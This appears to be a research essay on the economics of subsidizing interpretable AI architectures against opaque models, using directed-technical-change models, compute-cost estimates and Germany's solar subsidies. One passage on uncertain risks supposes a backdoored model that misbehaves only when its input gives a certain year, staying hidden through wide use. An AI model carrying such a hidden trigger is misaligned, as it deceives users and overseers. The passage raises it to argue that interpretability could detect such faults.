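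Myers compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning the grants differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. Winners published 16% to 24% more than losers (Dinerstein, 2019, *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*), and their papers were closer to the subject of the call. *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) reports that both effects faded after four to five years. A lasting change might need much larger sums.

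The published paper concludes that more productive scientists apply for targeted grants, which may still more than offset the extra cost. But tipping a field requires a lasting change in what researchers study, while a funder who only wants good papers on a subject can be satisfied with a temporary one.

Other evidence suggests that the effects are temporary or weak. The Research on Research Institute in London followed scientists' publications before, during and after grants for specific fields and found no long-term shift, according to Science|Business' *Study casts doubt on whether grants for specific fields can enduringly reshape what gets researched*. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compares EU and NIH programs and finds that strategic funding had more effect on which projects agencies funded than on what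 scientists then published. Interpretable AI would be especially prone to this problem, because researchers could describe much of their existing work as interpretability.

Scientists do respond when they lose money. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) examines US scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues and then found funding harder to get. Many changed topics, and those who did lost significantly less federal money, although they may have had better prospects anyway. A philanthropist can't put similar pressure on AI researchers, because the laboratories would keep paying for work on opaque models.

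*Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) warns that moving researchers away from familiar areas could make their work less influential, and agrees that the best way to promote a topic is to fund people already working on it. That is sensible advice for improving interpretable models, but tipping in the 2012 model requires half of all research effort, and the people already working on interpretable models account for far less than that.

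### How car makers responded to fuel prices

Companies may change direction more easily than individual scientists because they can reassign their engineers or hire new ones. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016), Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues tested whether companies do change direction, using car-industry patents from 80 countries over several decades. They counted patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen engines as clean and patents on combustion engines as dirty. "Grey" patents covered ways to make combustion engines use less fuel.

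Fuel prices differ between countries, and companies sell in different markets. The team therefore calculated a separate fuel price for each company, weighting national prices by where the company had patented before the study period. When fuel became more expensive in one country, a company that depended on that market had a stronger reason to respond than its rivals did.

Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, who co-wrote the study, give the estimates in a later review. When fuel prices were 10% higher, companies filed about 10% more clean patents, 3% more grey patents and 5% fewer dirty ones. At those rates, fuel prices would have to rise by about 60% to double the ratio of clean to dirty patents. The response is substantial but shows no sign of the sudden switch in the 2012 model.

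The study also found path dependence. Companies with more clean patents were more likely to produce further clean patents, and companies tended to follow the knowledge accumulating around them. In the simulations, path dependence widened the gap between clean and dirty knowledge when policy stayed the same. It also reduced the rise in fuel prices needed for clean technology to catch up, because each clean invention made the next more likely.

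By analogy, a large AI laboratory with years of experience in opaque models would be slow to change direction, but might keep to the new direction once it had changed. A new, specialized company such as Guide Labs has no such history. *Can adjustment costs in research derail the transition to green growth?* (Nowzohour, 2021) cites evidence from electricity that renewable technology narrowed its gap with fossil fuels mainly because new, specialized companies entered a growing market.

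Fuel prices influence companies through their customers, so this is better evidence for policies that make opaque models more expensive to use, such as liability rules, than for research grants. Patents also count inventions rather than people, so a company that filed more clean patents may have hired electrical engineers and kept its engine designers on the same work.

### Adding switching costs to the model

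Nowzohour put a cost of changing direction into the 2012 model. A scientist who has just moved to clean research is less likely to succeed during the first five-year period, and the loss grows with the number of others moving at the same time:

loss = (κ/2) × (share of all scientists who move)²

Here κ is the strength of the friction. The loss could come from retraining, or from the difficulty new companies have in raising money. Leaving out the small correction for research during the current period, the earlier rule for the subsidy becomes

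1 + q ≈ (Aₒ/Aᵢ)^k / (1 − loss)

The multiples below are calculated from this rule for ε = 3 and α = 1/3, with everyone moving at once.

| κ | Loss in the first period | Reward multiple for a gap of 2 | Reward multiple for a gap of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.5 | 21.5 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 2.7 | 22.7 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 3.4 | 28.7 |
| 1 | 50% | 5.0 | 43.1 |

Nowzohour first asked what would happen if a government used the best policy from the original model without knowing about the friction. Even a 5% loss made the policy fail, because the subsidy had been just high enough to attract scientists. With a slightly lower reward, none of them moved, dirty technology kept improving, and the economy ended in environmental disaster.

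That result is less alarming than it looks, because it assumes that scientists are identical and that the government pays the bare minimum. Among real researchers, a subsidy 5% too low would lose some people and keep others. Nowzohour also chose plausible values of κ rather than estimating them from data. Still, a safety margin is useful because underpaying can waste the whole subsidy, while overpaying wastes only some of it. The same policy also fails in Nowzohour's simulations if ε is lower than the government assumed, and nobody knows ε for AI.

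When the government does know about the friction, and κ is 0.5 or more, the best policy moves scientists over 10 to 30 years instead of five. Moving gradually helps because the loss grows with the square of the share who move at once. With κ at 0.5, moving everyone in one period cuts each scientist's chance of success by 25%, but moving a fifth of them in each period cuts it by only 1%. The move can't be too slow, though, because dirty technology improves in the meantime. The subsidy starts higher than in the original model but lasts about as long, 50 to 60 years in the energy calibration.

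Research on high-energy physicists supports the idea that the cost per person rises as more researchers change direction. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (2023) found that physicists' changes of topic broadly follow the pattern that requires the least new learning. The paper assumes a constant cost per person for simplicity, but notes that the cost would rise as less adaptable people had to move. The first few hundred recruits to interpretable architectures would therefore probably be the cheapest.

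Switching costs could also help a subsidy's effects last. Suppose that going back to opaque research would cost a researcher a quarter of the expected reward. With ε at 3, that researcher would stay in interpretable research without support at any gap below about 1.24, whereas the original model requires parity. The NIH evidence is discouraging, since scientists returned to their old interests within a few years. They had kept their old skills, so going back was easy. Switching to opaque research would be harder for someone trained only in interpretable models.

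### Why researchers must believe the money will last

Unlike the scientists in the 2012 model, real researchers deciding whether to retrain have to guess how long the subsidy will last. Suppose opaque work is worth 100 a year, subsidized interpretable work is worth 120, and retraining costs 60. Retraining pays off only if the subsidy lasts more than three years. A researcher who expects it to end after two, and would then go back to opaque work, needs more than 130 a year to switch, so a funder whom researchers don't trust has to pay more for the same result.

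Companies also have to guess future demand. Suppose an improvement to interpretable models would earn 10 a year for six years, but a planned rule requiring hospitals to use such models would raise that to 40 a year for the last three. The improvement would earn a total of 60 without the rule and 150 with it. If the same effort spent on opaque models would earn 120, the company should choose interpretable models only if it thinks the rule has more than a two in three chance of taking effect.

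Some evidence from the car industry suggests that such doubts matter. Fredriksson and Sauquet, cited by Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, found that fuel prices affected innovation most in countries with French civil law. One explanation is that companies there can be more certain about future legislation, though established firms may also lobby less in those countries.

The review also describes a model by Acemoglu and Rafey in which a government cannot commit to its future climate policy. Better geoengineering makes future environmental taxes less likely, so inventors do less clean research now, and emissions can rise. Post-hoc interpretability could have a similar effect. If companies expected regulators to eventually accept post-hoc explanations, they might stop developing interpretable architectures well before any rule changed.

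Near the tipping threshold, where either outcome is possible, researchers also have to guess what others will do. Suppose the gap is 1.1, ε is 3, and a direction's productivity doubles in one period if everyone works on it. Under the 2012 equations, interpretable research then pays 11% more than opaque research if all the other researchers work on it, but 30% less if none do. A researcher should switch to it only if at least 78% of the others seem likely to.

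In that situation, the funder might only need to promise to make up the shortfall for anyone who moved and found that others had not followed. If researchers believed the promise, they would all move and the funder would owe nothing, but if they doubted it, they would stay. Smulders and Zhou's model shows that such self-fulfilling outcomes don't depend on researchers being short-sighted.

Expectations can't make up for a large performance gap. At a gap of 2, with the other numbers unchanged, interpretable research would pay only half as much as opaque research even if every researcher switched to it. The illustrative gap for a model like Steerling-8B was 3.6, so a funder would have to pay for a lot of technical progress before researchers would switch because they expected others to.

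How the subsidy ends also affects whether researchers switch. If it stops on a fixed date, researchers who expect interpretable models to still be behind then have a reason not to join, and their absence makes it more likely that the models will be behind. A funder could instead promise to continue until the gap narrowed to a stated level. That promise would reassure researchers more but cost more to keep, and they would believe it more readily if the funder set the money aside at the start.

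### What a grant could change in AI

No estimate like Myers's seems to exist for AI researchers. Some of their switching costs should be lower than in medicine. A model like Steerling-8B relies mostly on standard chips and methods, so an engineer who knows how to train large models could quickly contribute to one. Weight-sparse models depart further from standard practice, so engineers would need more retraining to work on them.

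Having to leave an employer may be the larger obstacle. Researchers at the big laboratories who took an individual grant would give up their salary, their colleagues and their access to computing power. A funder can match the salary, but an ordinary project grant is not designed to do that. Paying a laboratory to reassign its own staff would avoid the problem, but the laboratory could claim the money for work it had already planned, and it could move people back when the payments stopped.

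A grant can buy computing power, but not a laboratory's private data and training code, or permission to experiment on its unreleased models. Assuming $2 per GPU-hour, Steerling-8B's pretraining would cost around $320,000, excluding failed runs and smaller experiments. Without that money, a researcher who wanted to work on interpretable models at this scale could not do so, however high their salary.

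Grants probably matter most to small companies. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous describe a study by Howell of US Department of Energy grants to small businesses. The grants increased innovation in several clean technologies but had no measurable effect in coal and natural gas, probably because companies in those industries were less short of cash. A start-up building interpretable models may need a grant to continue, while a large laboratory could accept one without changing its research.

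Publication is another obstacle because, as Myers notes, science rewards priority and prestige, which may not lead researchers to the work society needs. If reviewers and employers judge a model mainly by its benchmark scores, someone who builds a weaker but more readable one risks their career. A funder can pay for prizes, conferences and permanent jobs that reward readability. It can also require grant holders to publish their failures, as Guide Labs did, but it cannot make a laboratory publish what it wants to keep secret.

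Myers also points out that almost no major funder pays scientists simply to change direction, because grants are meant to produce research. A grant for switching to interpretable AI could cover a year of retraining, with no papers expected until the second year. Doctoral students might cost even less because they haven't specialized yet, but they would take years to train.

Money has the least influence on what researchers believe will work. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority because its experiments with them were disappointing. Convincing results from an interpretable model could likewise attract researchers. A funder can pay for attempts to build such a model but can't guarantee that any will succeed.

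## Whether the budget can outpace the opaque frontier

Even a convincing interpretable model would fall behind again unless somebody paid to improve it faster than laboratories improve opaque models. Catching up might cost a few billion dollars for a design that needs four times as much compute as an opaque model and can use nearly every advance made for opaque models. It would cost tens of billions, even on generous assumptions, for a design that needs a hundred times as much. Both sums are far above what funders appear to spend on all AI safety research.

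### The money on each side

IFP's estimate of roughly $100 million a year covers all technical research on AI misuse and misalignment. Interpretability gets only part of that, and much of that part goes to post-hoc research, so the share for interpretable architectures must be considerably smaller. The estimate probably leaves out some commercial spending, such as the cost of developing Guide Labs' own models.

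One item in a single laboratory's budget gives a sense of how much the opaque frontier spends. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put its median researcher's use of AI at $2,400 a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. IFP's $100 million would cover this expense for about 167 researchers, with nothing left for their salaries or for training a model. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest users' spending at as much as $23,000 a day. List prices overstate what the computing costs OpenAI itself, but the gap between its spending and IFP's budget is still very large.

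A proper comparison would separate post-hoc research from research on new architectures inside the laboratories too. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. If laboratories separately reported the compute they allocate to interpretable architectures each year, a funder could check whether a subsidy had added to their work or only paid for what they already planned.

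### What a training run costs

Pretraining Steerling-8B cost about $320,000 at the assumed $2 per GPU-hour. This stage used 1.2 trillion of Guide Labs' 1.35 trillion training tokens, so it took about 6.8×10²² of the model's 7.6×10²² training operations.

A frontier model takes far more. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that this figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model is rewarded for doing tasks well. A reply to that post points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more.

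A run of 10²⁶ operations is about 1,500 times the size of Steerling-8B's pretraining. On the same A100 chips, it would cost about $480 million. Newer H100 chips are about three times as fast, so at the same hourly price and efficiency the run would cost about $150 million.

| Training run | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B pretraining (A100) | 161,000 | $0.32 million |
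| Opaque model, 10²⁶ operations (H100) | 75 million | $150 million |
| Interpretable equivalent, compute multiple of 4 | 300 million | $600 million |
| Interpretable equivalent, compute multiple of 100 | 7.5 billion | $15 billion |

The last run would occupy about 860,000 H100s for a year. These figures exclude staff, failed runs and the smaller experiments that precede a large one, and H100s may well cost more than $2 an hour. IFP's entire $100 million, spent on one run, would buy about two thirds of the compute in the second row. At a multiple of 4, the resulting interpretable model would match an opaque one trained with about 1.7×10²⁵ operations, a sixth of that row's compute.

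### How fast opaque models improve

Developers also keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that costs $150 million to train this year would cost $25 million next year. Kaplan writes that such progress has contributed more than anything else to recent growth in model capabilities, though compute is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

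A smaller experiment found slower progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with every combination of each year's public training methods and each year's public data sets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains multiply to 44-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year. The small size of the models could explain some of the difference from sixfold, because many improvements help only in large training runs.

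A third measure is the loss of 13 OpenAI models on text from the company's own codebase, which OpenAI published in November 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), of the AI evaluation group METR, found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

Suppose an interpretable model's loss is always 0.05 higher than an opaque model's, as in the earlier illustration. It would trail the opaque frontier by a little over two years at the old pace, but by only about four months at the new one. The comparison is loose, because loss on OpenAI's code and loss on Guide Labs' text are different quantities. Still, a fast-moving frontier can shorten the delay for customers even while the compute multiple grows.

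The acceleration may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, forum user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once. If so, the average rate from late 2022 to November 2026 is a better guide. That average is about 0.05 a year, a third of the new pace. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but expects progress to keep accelerating. He also notes that OpenAI measured loss on a fairly small sample.

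Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent progress. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss still improve 52% as fast as the best open-weight models do overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. A funder who tracked only the difference in loss could therefore miss about half of the progress.

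### Which gains reach interpretable models

The frontier's speed matters less to an interpretable design that can use the same advances. Data is the easiest advance to share. Patel and Han found that gains from data and from models were mostly independent, so a better data set usually helps whatever the training method. Guide Labs chose the main source of Steerling-8B's text because it gave the best results among large public data sets. But the company had to label that text with concepts, a cost that developers of opaque models don't have, and it would have to do the same for each new data set.

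Advances in model design carry over less reliably. A concept module can sit on top of most new networks, but a weight-sparse model gets little from software written for dense ones. Patel and Han argue that research on models was valuable mainly because it made much larger training runs possible, by keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. If so, their 3.7-fold figure understates what a design loses when it can't use that research.

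At those yearly rates, an interpretable design that starts with a compute multiple of 4 stays at 4 if it receives every gain. If it receives all of the data gains but only half of the model gains (measured on a logarithmic scale), the multiple rises to about 12 after ten years. With all of the data gains and none of the model gains, it rises to about 35 over the same period.

Small experiments can hide this problem. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses improvements that do little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In its hypothetical example, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, is 1.1 times as efficient as a dense model at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. If an interpretable design couldn't use that method, a multiple of 4 in the small test would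 become about 15 in the large run. Guide Labs' matched comparisons stopped at 10²⁰ operations, so they can't rule out such a change. An interpretable design might also have advantages that appear only at scale, but nobody has funded the experiments to test this.

Reinforcement learning should work on interpretable models in principle. But it requires a model to generate enormous numbers of attempts, so a design that takes more compute to run would also take more compute at this stage. Developers would also need to check that the named concepts still meant the same thing afterwards.

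### Years until parity

Let M be the compute multiple, and let gᵢ and gₒ be the factors by which each direction's efficiency grows in a year. Interpretable growth includes everything the design takes from opaque research. The time until the two need equal compute is

years = ln M / ln(gᵢ/gₒ)

The growth rates in the table are assumptions.

| Yearly growth, opaque | Yearly growth, interpretable | Years from a multiple of 4 | Years from a multiple of 100 |
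|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2× | 2 | 6.6 |
| 2× | 3× | 3.4 | 11.4 |
| 6× | 7.2× | 7.6 | 25.3 |
| 6× | 6× | Never | Never |
| 6× | 3× | Never; the multiple doubles every year | Never; the multiple doubles every year |

When both directions improve at the same rate, the logarithm in the denominator is zero and the gap never closes, however fast they improve. Tripling efficiency every year would be remarkable for any research program, but in the last row the gap widens even at that pace.

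An interpretable design that can use every advance in opaque models needs only a little progress of its own. In the third row, it gets the full sixfold gain and adds 20% a year. If it could use only half of that gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, its own research would have to improve efficiency about 2.4-fold a year just to keep the multiple at 4. For a small program, the most valuable property of an interpretable design may therefore be compatibility with the large laboratories' future advances.

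The third row also gives a rough price for catching up. Suppose the funder pays for one interpretable model a year that matches a $150 million opaque one. The first costs $600 million, and the cost falls by a sixth each year as the multiple shrinks. Eight runs cost about $2.8 billion in total. If the multiple started at 100, the funder would need 26 runs, costing about $89 billion in total. These sums cover only training compute and assume that the cost of the opaque run never rises.

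Training at a hundredth of that scale would cut the first total to about $28 million, which a foundation could afford. It would provide evidence about the compute multiple, though by Davidson's argument the multiple might be higher at full scale. It would not produce a model that could compete with frontier models for customers. A funder might sensibly start this way and pay for a large run only if the multiple had been falling steadily.

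### AI agents as researchers

AI agents now do a growing part of AI research, which could help a small program more than a large one because the small program has fewer people. OpenAI reports that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of the tasks from researchers that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models.

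Checking training runs is equally useful for interpretable and opaque architectures. Inference code is a bigger problem for an unusual architecture because its developers can't just use the standard software. OpenAI's weight-sparse team postponed speeding up its training because that would have meant rebuilding code. An agent that could do such work well would remove this obstacle, but the November results suggest that agents are still weakest at roughly this kind of engineering.

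More agent activity has not yet produced a measured gain in discoveries. Fortune (2026) reports that experiments per OpenAI researcher reached a record in mid-August. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the available compute also grew substantially, so the agents can't account for all of the increase. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

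Anthropic's figures suggest a larger effect. Its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies individual researchers are more than twice as productive.

If agents double the speed of research on both opaque and interpretable models, the gap between them closes or widens faster, depending on which kind was already growing faster. In the table's second row, yearly growth rises from 2× to 4× for opaque models and from 3× to 9× for interpretable ones, so the time needed to close a fourfold gap falls from 3.4 years to 1.7. If the growth rates were swapped, the gap would widen by a factor of 2.25 a year instead of 1.5.

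Agents probably won't help opaque and interpretable research equally, because they save labor and interpretable experiments use more compute. The next table assumes that an opaque experiment costs $500 in labor and $500 in compute, and that agents halve the labor cost.

| Design | Cost per experiment before agents | Cost with agents | Extra experiments for the same money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | $1,000 | $750 | 33% |
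| Interpretable, multiple of 4 | $2,500 | $2,250 | 11% |
| Interpretable, multiple of 100 | $50,500 | $50,250 | 0.5% |

On these numbers, agents mainly speed up the leader. They would help interpretable research more if they found ways to reduce the compute multiple, or if small experiments were informative enough to replace large ones. Better data is another possible exception. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, notes that many past improvements in data are the kind that automated researchers could find by trial and error, and interpretable models can use most of them.

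People still choose what the agents work on. OpenAI wrote in September that its staff set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety researcher. If so, cheap research labor lowers the price of a program on interpretable architectures for an outside funder who wants to run one, but it doesn't make the laboratories more interested in those architectures. The funder would also pay retail prices for agents that the laboratories can use at cost and before release.

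### When cheaper compute makes AI less safe

Free or discounted compute is an obvious way to support interpretable models, but it can backfire if developers spend it on performance. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* examines this with a model in which each developer divides its compute between performance and safety:

performance = B × (compute for performance)ᵇ

safety = A × (compute for safety)ᵃ / performance^θ

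Safety here is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a value of 4 means an 80% chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how good the developer is at each task, and a and b measure how quickly extra compute helps. The most important term is the last one, θ, which measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it gets more capable. A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance, and every developer loses its prize if there is a disaster.

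If the developers are identical, cheaper compute for all of them reduces safety whenever θ is greater than a/b. For example, if a and b are both 0.5 and θ is 2, a developer that doubles its spending on both safety and performance lowers the odds of avoiding a disaster by 29%, because the gain in performance creates more danger than the extra safety work removes. With θ at 0.5, the same doubling raises the odds by 19%.

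Unless θ is low, a small subsidy to one developer reduces safety because it intensifies the race. A very large one makes a safe outcome almost certain, because rivals can no longer compete and the subsidized developer can be careful without losing the race. When the subsidy is a 50% discount and one developer is more productive than the others, subsidizing only the more productive one works best at moderately high values of θ. At higher values, it is best to give no subsidy.

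McKay Jensen and two coauthors checked these results by solving the model at many parameter values, but did not prove them in general. The large-subsidy result also depends on the prize having a fixed size. If better performance were valuable in itself, a developer with no serious rivals might keep trying to improve it.

A subsidy for interpretable architectures could avoid the problem if interpretable models were easier to make safe as they became more capable, which would lower θ. This is the main hope behind such models, and it is largely untested. The subsidy could also go wrong if a laboratory accepted free compute for an interpretable model it had planned anyway and moved its own compute to its opaque flagship. The funder would then have subsidized performance, even if a contract restricted how the laboratory used the donated chips. Giving the compute to universities and small companies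 that have no flagship model reduces this risk.

### When nobody knows which direction is better

Supporting the lagging technology may also be a mistake if its own risks are unknown. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, models two technologies that may each turn out to be harmful. Both start with the same chance of harm, which is at most one half. Society learns whether a technology is harmful only by using it, and a fixed group of scientists can improve either one over two periods.

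Gans finds two ways research can protect society if the leading technology proves harmful. One is to improve the alternative, so that society loses less by switching. The other is to "double down" on the leader until its benefits outweigh even a confirmed harm. Suppose each successful round of research adds 1 to a technology's value, and the possible harm is 1.5. After one success, a harmful technology is worth −0.5, so society should abandon it. After two, it is worth 0.5, so society should keep it. A technology that already has one success is more likely to reach two than a technology that has none.

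Wide use also reveals more about the leading technology's risks. In the model, if every sector uses one technology for a period and no harm appears, that technology is known to be safe, while the unused alternative is as uncertain as before. If each technology serves half of the economy and neither shows harm, an initial 50% chance of harm falls to 33% for both.

This is a serious objection to subsidizing interpretable models only for diversity, since opaque models have had enormous numbers of users and interpretable ones hardly any. But two of Gans's assumptions fit AI poorly. One is that the harm in the example can never exceed the benefit of two successes, so enough progress always makes the leader worth keeping. The harm from a catastrophe would not be limited in this way.

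The other assumption is that using a model reveals its harms. A model trained to misbehave only when its input gives a certain year could serve millions of people without incident until that year arrived. Interpretability is supposed to let researchers find such faults before anyone uses the model, but Gans's basic model excludes this way of learning. If interpretable models can provide that information, a subsidy buys knowledge about risk as well as an alternative technology. If they can't, the case for committing further to opaque models is stronger.

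### Choosing an instrument

A funder can support interpretable models in several ways, and each one changes a different term of the subsidy formula:

1 + q ≈ (ηₒ/ηᵢ) × (Aₒ/Aᵢ)^k / (1 + τ)^ε

The examples in the table start from a productivity gap of 2, with ε = 3 and α = 1/3. With these values, the reward for interpretable research must be about 2.5 times its unsubsidized level.

| Instrument | Term it changes | Example |
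|---|---|---|
| Research grant | Pays q directly | Paying 60% of research costs meets the requirement |
| Compute access | Raises ηᵢ, the success rate of interpretable research | Paying for the extra compute lowers the required factor from 6.3 to 2.5 |
| Prize | Pays q, but only after a success | The winner receives 150 on top of a market reward of 100 |
| Purchase commitment | Enlarges the market, which raises the unsubsidized reward | Adding 50% to interpretable revenue lowers the factor to 1.7 |
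| Charge on opaque models | Raises τ | A 20% charge lowers the factor to 1.5 |

The 6.3 in the compute row applies if compute is half the cost of an opaque experiment and interpretable experiments need four times as much of it. The same budget then pays for only 40% as many experiments, and the required reward rises in proportion. Compute access has a further advantage over a prize or purchase commitment because a higher ηᵢ also makes interpretable models improve faster, so it shortens the subsidy as well as lowering its rate. But it does not reduce the higher cost of running the finished model.

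Grants are the most flexible of the five. They can pay for retraining, concept libraries that any developer may use, and negative results. But the funder bears the cost when the research fails.

With a prize, the developer bears the risk of failure. If one attempt in five succeeds, a prize of 150 adds only 30 to the expected return from each attempt, and a small company may be unable to pay its staff until the result is known. Prizes suit goals that judges can test, such as matching an opaque model's loss with no more than twice the compute while passing a fixed test of interpretability. If the rules defined "interpretable" vaguely, developers could satisfy them with a model that nobody could understand.

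Purchase commitments work through revenue, so they are expensive when interpretable models are far behind. Suppose opaque models earn $50 billion a year and interpretable models $500 million. Interpretable research then needs about 100 times its unsubsidized reward. A promise to buy another $500 million of interpretable models would halve that multiple to 50, but it would cost five times IFP's estimate of yearly spending on misuse and misalignment research. The promise would be more useful in a narrow market such as medical advice, where a health service might already be a large share of demand. It would also put interpretable models into use, so people would learn about their faults.

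A charge on opaque models is the only one of these instruments that reduces their use directly, and it could raise money instead of spending it. But a government would have to define an opaque model in law and set a rate without knowing how much harm such models do. Gans finds that liability for actual harm often works better than restrictions imposed in advance, because developers and users take account of the harm they expect while researchers continue to learn about it. Liability works only if a victim can trace the harm to a model and the company responsible can pay. Faults that stay hidden, or do more damage than any company could cover, would still need a charge or a rule in advance.

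## What past subsidies achieved

Germany made a very large purchase commitment for solar power. Solar power initially cost up to ten times as much as coal power, and closing that gap took about twenty years and cost Germany alone around €100 billion. In AI, a Canadian institute helped keep neural network research going for about a million dollars a year, until better data and chips made the networks competitive. DARPA, the US defense research agency, funded four years of research on explainable AI, but most of the field kept developing opaque models.

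| | Solar power in Germany | Neural networks in Canada | DARPA's Explainable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting gap | Up to 10 times the cost of coal power | Not measured, but few researchers believed in the approach | Not measured |
| Money | About €100 billion by 2020 | Roughly CA$1 million a year | No reliable total |
| Years | 2000 to today | 2004 to today | 2017 to 2021 |
| What closed the gap | Research, larger factories, cheaper materials | Large data sets and graphics processors | It did not close |
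| Did the direction continue unaided? | Some large plants since 2020, but not most rooftops | Yes, with money from companies | Work continued, but opaque models stayed dominant |

### The price Germany guaranteed

Germany's Renewable Energy Sources Act took effect in April 2000 and guaranteed a fixed price, called a feed-in tariff, for solar electricity. According to the IEA's *Renewable Energy Sources Act*, each plant kept its price for twenty years, but the price offered to new plants fell by 5% a year from 2002. The guarantee gave investors a predictable income, and the scheduled cuts pushed manufacturers to make panels cheaper each year.

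Germany paid close to 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for power from panels installed before 2009, according to Energy Transition's *How Germany helped bring down the cost of PV* (2016). Wirth (2025), in *Recent Facts about Photovoltaics in Germany*, puts the running cost of coal power at 3 to 7 cents, so solar cost roughly ten times as much. This ratio somewhat overstates the gap, because the coal figure is recent and leaves out both the cost of building the power station and the damage from pollution.

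The gap was smaller for a household that could use its own solar power instead of buying from the grid. Grid electricity cost about 14 cents in 2000, according to *Germany's Energiewende* (Andor, Frondel and Vance, 2017), so solar was about 3.6 times as expensive for that household.

In the 2012 model, with ε at 3, a tenfold price difference makes research on the cheaper technology 100 times as profitable as research on the more expensive one. Germany addressed this gap mainly by creating a market for solar panels through feed-in tariffs. The tariffs have cost €9–10 billion a year since about 2014, whereas Wirth puts federal spending on solar research at €73 million in 2023.

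### Why the bill kept growing

The solar subsidy cost little in its first years. The table uses Andor and colleagues' figures for the net cost, which is what consumers paid for solar power beyond its market value.

| Year | Solar capacity (gigawatts) | Net cost that year (€ billion) | Total since 2000 (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2004 | 1.11 | 0.27 | 0.5 |
| 2008 | 6.12 | 1.96 | 5.7 |
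| 2012 | 33.03 | 7.94 | 27.4 |
| 2015 | 39.80 | 9.40 | 54.2 |

Nearly 90% of the spending up to 2015 came after 2008. Panel prices had fallen faster than the tariff, so solar panels became a very good investment and Germans installed far more than expected. *Solarweltmeister Deutschland?*, whose subtitle calls the policy a hugely expensive mistake, estimates the subsidies for panels installed between 2000 and 2010 at €82 billion, almost three times an earlier forecast. The estimate is higher than the total in the table because it includes payments Germany still owed under the twenty-year guarantees.

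A funder who promised to pay a fixed price for every use of an interpretable model would take the same risk. If the models became cheaper quickly, the program would succeed but could cost far more than planned. The funder could cap total spending in advance or have the price it pays fall automatically as sales rose.

Public support also weakened as the bill grew. In surveys described by Andor and colleagues, the average amount Germans would pay for green electricity fell by about 17% in the two years to 2015, although 88% still favored subsidizing renewable energy that year.

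Researchers disagree about how much the policy cost. Wirth, of the solar research institute Fraunhofer ISE, cites a study which found that wind and solar saved consumers €71 billion between 2011 and 2018 by lowering wholesale electricity prices, after subtracting the subsidies. Andor and colleagues consider the policy highly cost-ineffective, partly because Europe caps total emissions, so a cut in Germany allows other countries to emit more.

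### What made solar panels cheap

Much of the fall in the cost of solar panels happened before Germany's law. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, estimate that panels cost $29.07 per watt in 1980, $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012, all in 2015 dollars. The cost fell by a factor of about seven from 1980 to 2001 and nearly four from 2001 to 2012.

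To find out why solar panels became cheaper, the team wrote the cost of a panel as an equation with terms for factors such as its efficiency, the silicon it uses and the size of the factory. They then calculated how much of the fall in cost came from the change in each term.

| Source of the cost reduction | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Panels convert more light to power | 24% | 12% |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 22% | 14% |
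| Cheaper silicon | 18% | 3% |
| Less silicon needed | 15% | 8% |
| Larger silicon wafers | 11% | 16% |
| Larger factories | 8% | 36% |
| Fewer faulty products | 7% | 7% |
| Other changes in factory costs | −5% | 4% |

A typical factory produced 1 megawatt of solar panels a year in 1980, 13 megawatts in 2001 and 1,000 megawatts in 2012. Over the whole period, Kavlak and colleagues attribute 59% of the fall in cost to research, 22% to economies of scale and 7% to routine experience in manufacturing.

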